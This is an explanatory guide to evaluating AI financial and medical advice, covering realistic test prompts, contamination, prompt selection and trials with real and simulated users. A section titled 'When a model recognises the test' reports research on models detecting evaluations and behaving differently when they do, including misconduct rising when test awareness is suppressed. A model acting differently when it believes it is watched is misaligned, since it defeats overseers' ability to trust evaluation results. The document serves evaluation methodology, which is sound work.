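In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used a detailed life-cycle model to judge GPT-5.2's answers to prompts that respondents had written. People who followed the advice would come closer to the theory by putting more money in diversified share funds, keeping larger savings buffers and holding fewer stocks at older ages. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, chatbots were less good at adjusting their advice after a shock such as unemployment, and they let the mix of investments drift.

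The invented client's four replies get different verdicts from the four standards:

| Advice | Suitability | Diversification and fees | Advisers | Simple life-cycle theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Half shares, half bonds | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| World share fund | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Five technology companies | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

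Advice to invest in the five technology companies fails under every standard, even though they could easily earn the most over the next year. An evaluator can count such advice as a mistake without deciding which standard is right, just as Party C was a bad match for the voter under any weights. When the standards disagree, the evaluator should choose one based on the decision that the evaluation informs. A debt charity worried about clients losing their rent money needs to assess suitability. Life-cycle theory is more useful to a pension provider whose customers won't touch their savings for 30 years.

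### Why studies find both too much risk and too little

Winder and colleagues found that models made portfolios riskier, while the King's study found most models too cautious. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different risks. A portfolio with 70% in government bonds and 30% in Nvidia is cautious overall but badly diversified. Winder and colleagues even counted it as a concentration risk when Copilot put over 46% of cautious investors' money into government bond funds. Each study could hardly have found what the other did, given its design. Winder and colleagues' benchmark was entirely in shares, so no ordinary portfolio could hold a higher proportion of shares. The models in the King's study chose from seven ready-made portfolios, so they could not put a fifth of the money into one company.

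The wording of the prompt also affects the advice. Carlin and colleagues asked for portfolios that would beat a market index, which encourages a model to pick a few exciting companies. Choukhmane and colleagues used ordinary people's questions and found that GPT-5.2 favoured diversified funds. Carlin's team also tested a version of ChatGPT 5.2, so the age of the model can't easily explain the contrast. Winder and colleagues showed the effect directly by adding a request to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification. The share that ChatGPT put in US companies fell to about 80%, and its preference for heavily traded stocks was no longer significantly above the benchmark's.

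Models also differ in their default attitude to risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that Llama leaned towards caution, Gemini was moderate and GPT was somewhat aggressive. In the King's study, some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did. A result about "AI advice" based on a few models from one year may therefore not hold for the next year's models.

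The same model can give advice that is too cautious for some clients and too risky for others. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that real households like their 100 test clients hold between 26% and 37% of their financial assets in stocks, whatever their stated appetite for risk. The share that the models recommended was 48 to 72 percentage points higher for clients who gave the most adventurous answer about risk than for those who gave the most cautious one. GPT-6.1 Sol recommended no stocks for the most cautious clients, so compared with real households, its advice was too cautious for them and too adventurous for the clients at the other extreme. Its average recommendation could still look sensible, so an evaluator should report the share in stocks for each type of client, and report separately how concentrated those stocks are.

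## Where do realistic test prompts come from?

The wording of a prompt can change the advice a model gives, so an evaluation needs prompts that resemble what the model's intended users would type and omit the facts they would omit. Evaluators have five main sources of such prompts, each with a different weakness.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Privacy | Control over the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
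| Logs of real chats | High, if the users resemble the people in the claim | Often free to obtain, slow to filter | Serious risk, especially for health and money | Low |
| Prompts commissioned from the public | Fairly high, though the writers may have no pressing problem | A payment to each writer | Low risk with consent | Moderate |
| Scenarios written by experts | Accurate facts, often unnatural wording | Hours of expert time | Little risk if the cases are fictitious | High |
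| Templates with slots to fill | Depends on who wrote the templates | Very low per prompt | Little risk once personal details are gone | High |
| Prompts written by a model | Often too tidy and complete | Very low, plus the cost of checking | Little risk unless the examples are private | High after checking |

Doctors know which facts determine how urgent a case is, so the scenarios they write are usually sound but tend to include every relevant fact, which makes them less realistic. An evaluator can avoid this by having experts decide the facts and someone else write the prompts. The student's design allows for this, because two clinicians label the 40 scenarios and each scenario then needs five wordings, which someone else could write.

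### Logs of real chats

The best-known public log is WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a page on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, and collected their conversations with consent. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the first million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and include users' locations and scrambled internet addresses. Real users wrote the prompts, but people who find a free chatbot on a developers' website probably aren't typical patients or savers.

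Only a small part of such a log concerns any one subject. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 14,727 relevant prompts in 3.2 million WildChat conversations. Many of the rest are repetitive, because some users connected automated programs that sent almost the same request repeatedly. One simple remedy, from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), is to group prompts that share their first 100 characters and keep at most five from each group. Filtering also affects variety. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a random sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent model-written datasets, but a filtered sample of 5,000 users was.

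Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used conversation logs to build *IssueBench*, a controlled test of whether models favour one side when people ask for help writing about political issues. They began with 1.77 million opening prompts from five logs. Keeping only English prompts and removing obvious coding requests left 408,100, of which a model classified 32,100 as political. The researchers sorted these into clusters and drew 212 issues from them, such as AI regulation.

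To preserve the way people phrase their requests, four graduate students went through 8,700 political writing requests and replaced each issue with a blank, leaving the spelling and punctuation alone. One template is "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Combining 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gives 2,490,576 prompts.

The researchers ran a subset of 636,000 prompts on eight models from late 2024. With neutral wording, each model took one stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues, though that stance was sometimes neutral. The researchers had survey data for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of them. Thousands of templates make it unlikely that one odd phrasing produced these results.

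IssueBench prompts combine a template and a topic that each came from a real user, but many of the combinations did not. For example, one user asked for a chaotic rap and another asked about cryptocurrency rules, but perhaps nobody asked for a chaotic rap about cryptocurrency rules. This matters little for a poem but more for a description of symptoms, because a patient's facts have to fit together. A template that begins "I've had this for years" would contradict a scenario about a sudden swelling. The student could still borrow openings and closing questions from real messages.

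Conversation logs about health and money also contain things people would not want strangers to read. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers, recommends using real data that the evaluator has permission to read. The next best options are working with experts who already have access and removing personal details, with model-written prompts as the last resort. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying details beforehand, and the researchers published only totals and rates. A student has no such log. Automatic removal can also miss details, so learning from the style of real messages is safer than publishing them.

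### What a thousand people asked about money

Paying people to write prompts avoids most of the privacy problem. Choukhmane and colleagues, who compared AI advice with life-cycle theory, recruited a broadly representative sample of US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person wrote three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending and one asking for advice on investing.

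The researchers kept 952 of the 999 people who finished. They dropped 14 whose answers were unusable and 33 whom Prolific had flagged as probably using an AI model to write their answers. Anyone who commissions prompts from people now needs to check for AI use, because otherwise chatbots will write some of the prompts.

The messages were short. The description of a person's finances averaged 43 words, and the two requests averaged 27 words each. Only 65% of the descriptions included a number, and only 34% included a dollar amount. One 23-year-old asked, "at 30,000 a year what should my spending look like?"

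To see where the advice would lead, the researchers simulated the lives of 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they drew a message by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the age, income and savings in it with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then applied that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns before moving to the next year. This method keeps people's wording while letting the researchers control the numbers. The student could do something similar with ages and durations.

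They then replaced the public's messages with a structured "academic" prompt. It told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning, listed the person's income and every account balance, and stated what return to expect on savings. The advice came closer to theory. The share of recommended saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 30.7% to 14.6%, and the share of recommended retirement withdrawals that stayed within the popular rule of thumb of 4% of savings a year fell from more than 85% to 8.8%. With the academic prompt, people who lost their jobs also cut their spending less.

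The difference also shows in how patient a person would have to be for the advice to suit them. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value a person puts on spending next year relative to spending this year. The advice given in response to the public's messages would suit someone with a discount factor of 1.044, who cares more about next year than this one. For the academic prompt, the figure was 0.99. The mix of investments still drifted with the market under the academic prompt.

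An evaluator who used only the academic prompt would therefore overestimate the quality of the advice that ordinary people get. The result doesn't show which part of the prompt helped, because the prompt added missing facts, a professional role and the theory's own assumptions together. It also said that the client didn't care about leaving money to anyone, which makes spending more in retirement an obvious recommendation.

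People's questions also affected the advice they got. The researchers repeated the simulation using messages from one group at a time, keeping luck in jobs and markets the same. By age 60, simulated wealth was 4.1% lower with messages from people who knew less about finance, 4.1% lower with women's messages and 5.7% lower with messages from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice. The first two gaps arose mainly because the model recommended fewer stocks, and the third because it recommended saving less. The researchers summarise the gaps as 4% to 5% of wealth at retirement. These figures assume that people follow the advice every year of their lives.

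The gap between men and women could come from their questions or from the model's treatment of them. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, much as in a counterfactual pair. They then fitted

Y = β<sub>D</sub>·(a woman wrote it) + β<sub>S</sub>·(the label says woman) + group effects

where *Y* is the recommended share in stocks and other risky assets, each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the group effects account for age, income and employment. The estimate of β<sub>D</sub> was −0.92 percentage points and that of β<sub>S</sub> was −0.54. The total gap was 1.46 points, and 0.92/1.46, or nearly two-thirds, came from what people asked. Men mentioned stocks more often, and women mentioned debt and savings deposits more often.

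The two-thirds figure applies only to prompts that didn't originally mention gender. Across all prompts, the gap in risky assets was larger, at 3.48 points, and the share due to the model might be different. The finding still means that if one person writes all the prompts, an evaluation can detect a model that treats users unfairly because of a label, but will miss the larger difference that comes from people asking different questions.

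Commissioned prompts still differ from real ones. The researchers told respondents to include any details that might help, which probably made the messages fuller than usual, and nobody could answer a model's follow-up questions. The problem is worse for prompts about symptoms, because healthy volunteers have to imagine being ill.

### Why "write 50 test questions" gives generic ones

According to *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (Husain, 2026), a team that skips all this and asks a model for 50 test queries usually gets 50 generic questions.

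A model asked to write "a medical question" tends to choose the most common complaints, because it produces text that is probable given its instructions. Suppose it writes about a swollen calf in 0.5% of its replies. Across 50 separate requests, the chance of getting at least one question about a swollen calf is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Asking for all 50 questions in one reply reduces exact repetition, but the request still doesn't specify which differences matter to the person asking.

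The sentences in model-written prompts are also too orderly. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 reconstructed the hidden last user message in each of 998 WildChat conversations. A model grader scored the messages on how much they resembled a user's, giving the real ones an average of 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The largest difference was in how users and GPT-5 paced information. GPT-5 had the earlier conversation to imitate, so a model without one may well do worse.

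*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how prompt construction affects measurements of political stance, lists signs that distinguish real messages from invented ones. Real users write to get something done, leave out context, and send anything from three words to a rambling paragraph. Invented messages are more likely to be evenly balanced and complete, like an exam question. Telling the model to "be realistic" rarely fixes this, partly because the instruction doesn't specify which facts a real patient would mention last.

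### A procedure that works better

Husain and Shankar recommend first choosing the *dimensions* along which prompts should differ, based on where the evaluator expects the model to fail. The student expects models to miss urgency when the writer plays it down or buries an important fact. The student therefore varies the main complaint (20 complaints), the urgency (same-day care or can wait) and the writing style (five styles). This gives 20 × 2 × 5 = 200 combinations, with one prompt for each.

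The next step is to fill part of the grid by hand. *AI Evals* suggests writing 20 combinations before asking a model for more, because writing them reveals which combinations make no sense. A model can then propose more complaints and, in a separate request, turn each combination into a message. Using separate requests makes the phrasing less repetitive. For the student, each complaint also needs a list of facts that a clinician has approved.

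For the woman with the sore calf, the list is soreness since yesterday, swelling, warmth and an eleven-hour flight two days ago. In the matching non-urgent scenario, both calves ache equally the day after a hill run, with no swelling or warmth.

The student now needs *seed examples*, real messages for the model to imitate. Ten or twenty are enough to start. Friends can write them from a list of facts in note form, since people who read full sentences tend to copy them. The student gives the model the facts, the style and two or three seeds about other complaints, and asks for one message at a time. The invented results for the calf might look like this:

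| Style | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clinical | Unilateral left calf swelling, warmth and tenderness since yesterday, after an 11-hour flight two days ago. How soon should I be assessed? |
| Plain | My left calf has been sore since yesterday. It's swollen and feels warm. I was on an 11-hour flight two days ago. Should I see a doctor? |
| Rambling | Sorry if this is silly. Got home two days ago, 11 hours on the plane and no sleep, then straight back to work. Since yesterday my left calf's been sore, I thought I'd slept on it funny, but it's swollen and warm too. Busy week, so is it worth bothering anyone? |
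| Terse | left calf sore + swollen since yest, warm too. 11hr flight 2 days ago. dr or no |
| Vague | my left leg's been a bit off since yesterday, the calf's kind of sore and puffy and warmer than the other one. maybe from sitting 11 hours on the plane the day before? what do i do |

Even the vague version contains every fact, as the specification requires. Many people probably send something closer to "leg feels weird since my trip, normal?", but such prompts belong in a separate set, where asking for more information counts as a good reply.

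None of the prompts mentions whether the patient is short of breath. Breathlessness would make the case an emergency, but the label would still be "today".

After drafting, the student removes near-duplicates. Software can compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and flag pairs that are unusually close. The five versions of one scenario should be close in meaning, so the student looks for different scenarios that describe the same case, and for versions of a scenario that differ by only a word or two. The arena-in-12-weeks guide warns that automatic checks miss some repeats, so a person should read both the flagged prompts and a sample of those that passed.

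People also have to check the facts. The same guide includes a recorded run in which a model drafted six questions and then graded them all 10 out of 10, though two had their answer labels reversed. For those two, the grader's explanations described the correct option while the label named the other one. The student should ask somebody who hasn't seen the scenario to list the facts in each message, then compare that list with the original. A model can remove the reason for urgency by rewriting "swollen and warm" as "a bit tight", or create an emergency by adding chest pain. *AI Evals* names medicine as a field where model-written data often lacks subtlety and is hard to validate, so a clinician should read the final versions too.

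The student then compares the test prompts with real messages on length, spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and how often writers leave out an important fact. The last figure will differ by design, and the student should say so. The real messages must come from a similar use, because real prompts vary widely. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat's prompts are on average about ten times as long as those people sent to chatbots with web search.

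A good final check on realism is a blind test in which someone tries to separate 50 real messages from 50 generated ones. Someone guessing would sort about 50 correctly, and between 40 and 60 in roughly 95% of such tests. If the reader gets 75 right, something gives the generated messages away, and asking the reader what it was may be more useful than the score.

Finally, the student keeps an audit record that lists each prompt's scenario, style and seeds, the model and its version, the exact request, any later edits, and who checked the prompt and when. The record should also include rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them. Without this information, another researcher couldn't tell whether the student dropped a prompt because it had a factual error or because a favourite model did badly on it.

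### When a model recognises the test

Realism also matters because a model that can detect it is being tested may behave differently than it does with the public.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 records, a mix of both, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark. Each record's score was the share of answers that said "test". The models' AUROC, the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three big companies did better than its predecessors. In 2025, a team led by Joe Needham found AUROCs of up to 0.83 among nine models, and 0.95 for tests in which the model acts as an agent.

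These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. There are signs that models also recognise tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made misconduct more likely in some tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research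 in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and research in which the direction of the effect varied from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator withheld its verdict on a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

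Most of this research concerns misconduct, where a model might have something to hide. The effect on advice about a sore calf could be much smaller, though a prompt that looks like an exam question might still prompt a more careful answer. Even a modest effect could distort a comparison. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test prompts, its measured under-triage rate is

measured rate = r·u<sub>test</sub> + (1 − r)·u<sub>real</sub>

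where *u*<sub>test</sub> is its rate when it recognises a test and *u*<sub>real</sub> its rate when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models both have rates of 6% and 16%. The newer one recognises 90% of the prompts and scores 7%. The older one recognises half of them and scores 11%. The newer model looks safer, but real patients would get equally good advice from both.

Models are less likely to suspect a test when the prompts come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely with replayed ChatGPT conversations as in ordinary use, and far more often with traditional tests. The student can at least avoid obvious clues, such as an instruction to answer with one letter. The student can also mix a sample of the prompts with real messages and ask each model, in separate conversations, whether each one came from a test.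 If one model is much better at telling the prompts from the real messages, any lead it has over the others deserves less trust.

### When the test is in the training data

A public test set and its answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers instead of working them out, as GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to do with share prices from 2022. If it has memorized a fraction *c* of the answers and gets a fraction *a* of the rest right, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model that would get 80% of new questions right scores 85% if it has memorized a quarter of the test answers.

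A drop in score on freshly written questions suggests memory, but the new questions might simply be harder. An older model, whose training ended before the test came out, helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the new model gets 92% on the public questions and 84% on fresh ones, while the older model gets 80% and 79%. The fresh questions seem to be about one point harder, so exposure probably accounts for most of the new model's eight-point drop. (These figures are invented too.)

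Public logs carry the same risk. Developers use WildChat to train models to follow instructions, so a prompt copied from it word for word may already be in a model's training data. This is another reason to imitate the style of real messages but write new facts.

The surest protection is to keep some prompts private. The student could publish the specification and half of the scenarios, and keep the other half and all its reference answers for testing later models. Running a test can leak it if the provider trains on what users send, so the student should check each provider's policy. Running an open-weight model on the student's own computer avoids this risk. Because private prompts make the results harder for others to check, the student should offer them to researchers who agree not to post them.

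### Prompts chosen because a model failed

Evaluators often collect prompts that have caused trouble before. This makes sense for a company fixing its product, but such prompts are poorly suited to estimating how often a model fails or comparing it with other models.

Suppose Model A and Model B each under-triage on 20 of the student's 100 urgent prompts, and that five of those prompts defeat both. If the student tries out drafts on Model A and keeps only the 20 that it gets wrong, Model A fails all 20 when the test is run again and Model B fails five. Two equally good models now have failure rates of 100% and 25%. (This assumes that they repeat their mistakes exactly. With some randomness the gap would be smaller, but still unfair.)

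Williams and colleagues compared difficult prompts with a representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast whether each of several kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the true rate changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on prompts that earlier models had handled badly were right in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance.

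The representative sample did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change, and one kind of cheating was 21 times as common as forecast. The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved. With WildChat in place of OpenAI's private logs, the forecasts were weaker but still informative, so outside researchers can use the method too.

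The student's set isn't a representative sample, since half of its patients need same-day care. It can still be fair to all three models if the student chooses scenarios for their medical features rather than for any one model's replies. If the pilot shows that the urgent cases are too easy, the student can add patients with subtler symptoms and keep them all, including those that every model gets right. Prompts chosen because a particular model failed them can go in a separate set, labelled with how the student found them.

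## Do tests without real users predict what happens to real users?

An evaluation that stops at the model's reply doesn't measure what the reader does next, however realistic the prompt is. The student can count how often a model writes "see a doctor today", but that count doesn't show whether people go, which is what the welfare office wants to know. The best evidence of how much the two can differ comes from an Oxford trial, which found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted well how real people would do.

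### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having certain symptoms at home and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

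The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. In each scenario, people chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each person did up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses in total.

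The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

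Asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous, as Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. But the trial doesn't show that it is more dangerous than searching the web. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers checked how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversations, which separates problems during the conversations from problems afterwards.

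| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone and in 69% of conversations with users, but users named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. More than half of the drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Command R+ did worst at naming conditions when tested alone and best in conversation. Its lead in conversation is within the margin of error, but it is a reason not to assume that the model that does best alone will also do best with users.

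The scoring may explain part of the second drop. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants named only 1.33. But participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. The doctors' list included 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested and 38.7% of those participants named, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

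The researchers closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user with a gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

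The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on an unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a person in Britain.

Bean and colleagues report two conversations in which users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. Both users mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the first user had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The second reply was still bad advice, because the symptoms both users mentioned were alarming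 enough on their own, and asking when the headache started would probably have revealed that it was sudden.

Some users made good advice less likely by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress. One explained their decision by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Others did better than the model. In one case, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the user corrected it and reached the right answer.

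### Two cheaper substitutes

A trial like this is slow, so the researchers checked whether quicker tests would have predicted its results. They first selected 236 exam-style questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. They compared each model's score on the questions about a condition with how well its users did on the matching scenario. The scores were largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

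The exam scores for single conditions are imprecise because there were only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. This alone would weaken any relationship between exam scores and results with real users, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap between them. Exam questions also supply the facts that participants left out, so there is little reason to expect exam scores to reveal problems caused by missing facts.

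The second substitute was a simulated user. GPT-4o played the patient, and the researchers instructed it to use everyday language, invent no symptoms and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It read a scenario, talked to one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each model, 300 conversations in total.

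The simulated users did better than people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, so on that measure, adding a simulated patient made the test hardly any harder than giving the model the whole case.

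A simulation that overestimates people's scores could still be useful if simulated users did worse on the same scenarios as people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's scores from simulated users' scores across each model's ten scenarios. For the choice of action with GPT-4o, the slope was 0.33, so where simulated users did 30 points better, people did about 10 points better. The slopes for Llama 3 and Command R+ were 0.31 and 0.20, with margins of error that included zero. For named conditions, none of the three slopes was distinguishable from zero.

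Ten scenarios per model can't rule out a moderate relationship, and three models are too few to show whether either substitute would rank models correctly. The researchers also added these comparisons after registering their plan for the trial. Still, the evidence is strong enough that an evaluator who wants to replace people with simulated users should have to show that simulated users predict what happens with real ones.

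### What has changed since 2024

Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, so their trial provides little direct evidence about current models. A better model could help by asking for facts that people leave out and by giving one clear instruction instead of several possible diagnoses. The researchers call their results a lower bound on what models can do, but say it is unclear whether higher test scores will mean better results with users.

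Two newer studies tested chatbots with people who had health concerns of their own. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the specialised chatbots as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and people who used them more often felt prepared. Because all three groups used AI, the study can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, and people who feel prepared may still make bad decisions.

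For *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers added a chatbot to the online appointment system of a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, to study the preferences patients would bring to the consultation. Models tend to be cautious about medication, so patients might arrive less willing to take a drug and more interested in tests. An evaluation that ends with the chatbot's reply could not detect this effect.

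Neither study repeats the Oxford comparison with newer models, and many evaluations still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested emergency triage tools. GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, played the patient and helped grade the results. People also rated the results for 40 cases, which is a useful check on the model's grading. But a patient played by the same model as the adviser may describe symptoms in the way the adviser handles best.

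### Can simulated users be improved?

Research outside medicine has found that simulated users are consistently too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom frustrated or ambiguous, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave the agent better reviews than people did.

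The size of the error can depend on who the real users are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were politer and asked more questions, and they were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Evaluators who rely on simulated users could therefore overlook the people a model serves worst.

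One remedy is to train the simulator on what real users type. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that when Naous and colleagues did this, the assistants they tested appeared to perform substantially worse. This could mean only that the simulator was more difficult, but another experiment suggests that learning from real users also makes simulators more useful. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained one assistant with a simulator that had learned from real users and another with a model that was only told to act like a user. People preferred the first assistant in 57.3% of comparisons.

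Another remedy is to control how much the simulated user reveals. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes conversations created to train a medical model, in which the simulated patient's first message gives minimal, partial or full information. The probability of each level is based on annotations of 10,965 real health conversations. The remaining facts stay in a private record that the simulated patient can draw on later. A simulated version of the woman with the sore calf could then begin with the soreness and mention the flight only if asked. The method is promising, but it was designed to train a model rather than test one, and a simulated patient who leaves out realistic details at first still may not read the reply as a person would.

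*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. It collected 909 conversations in which people used AI for maths tutoring or writing documents, then had simulated users rate the assistants. When the simulator had a profile of the person's background and writing style, its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Medical advice may be harder to test this way, because patients often can't tell whether the advice is good, whereas people who ask for a letter can usually judge the draft.

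### Microsoft's stepwise diagnosis

Microsoft's October 2026 study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had a much more impressive result than the Oxford trial, but it tested the system without real users. The system and a group of physicians each started with a short summary of a case and had to ask for everything else. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

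In the first version of the test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a language model called the Gatekeeper held the whole case file. At each step, the system or physician could ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis. The Gatekeeper revealed a finding only when asked for it specifically, and it refused vague requests. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers added up the cost of the medical tests so that ordering everything would count against a participant.

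An early version of the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the file didn't contain a requested result. This revealed which questions didn't lead toward the diagnosis, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. Simulated patients present the same problem if they say "I don't know" to every question the scenario's author didn't anticipate, because the model can learn which facts matter from the questions they do answer.

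Unlike an exam, this design can test whether a system knows what to ask. One of Nori and colleagues' sample questions is whether the patient has travelled recently, which someone needed to ask the woman with the sore calf. But the Gatekeeper answers in clinical language and doesn't simulate a patient who forgets, misunderstands or gets bored. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. This shows that it rarely revealed too much, not that it behaved like a patient. The test also doesn't require anyone to understand the diagnosis or act on it.

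| Design | Who supplies the facts | Who decides | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The examiner, all at once | The model | Whether the model has the knowledge |
| Microsoft's stepwise cases | A model with the case file, when asked | The system or physician | Whether it asks for the right facts and reaches the diagnosis |
| Oxford trial | A person who has read a scenario | The same person | Whether people choose better with a chatbot than without one |
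| Trial with patients | A person who is ill | The patient, often with a doctor | Whether care or health improves |

The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. A system could diagnose very well when a Gatekeeper answers its questions and still do little for a person who mentions half their symptoms and stops reading after the first paragraph. It could also do much better than the 2024 models, because asking good questions would address the first of the two losses Bean and colleagues found. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study should show how well the system works with patients' own descriptions, though not necessarily whether it improves their health.

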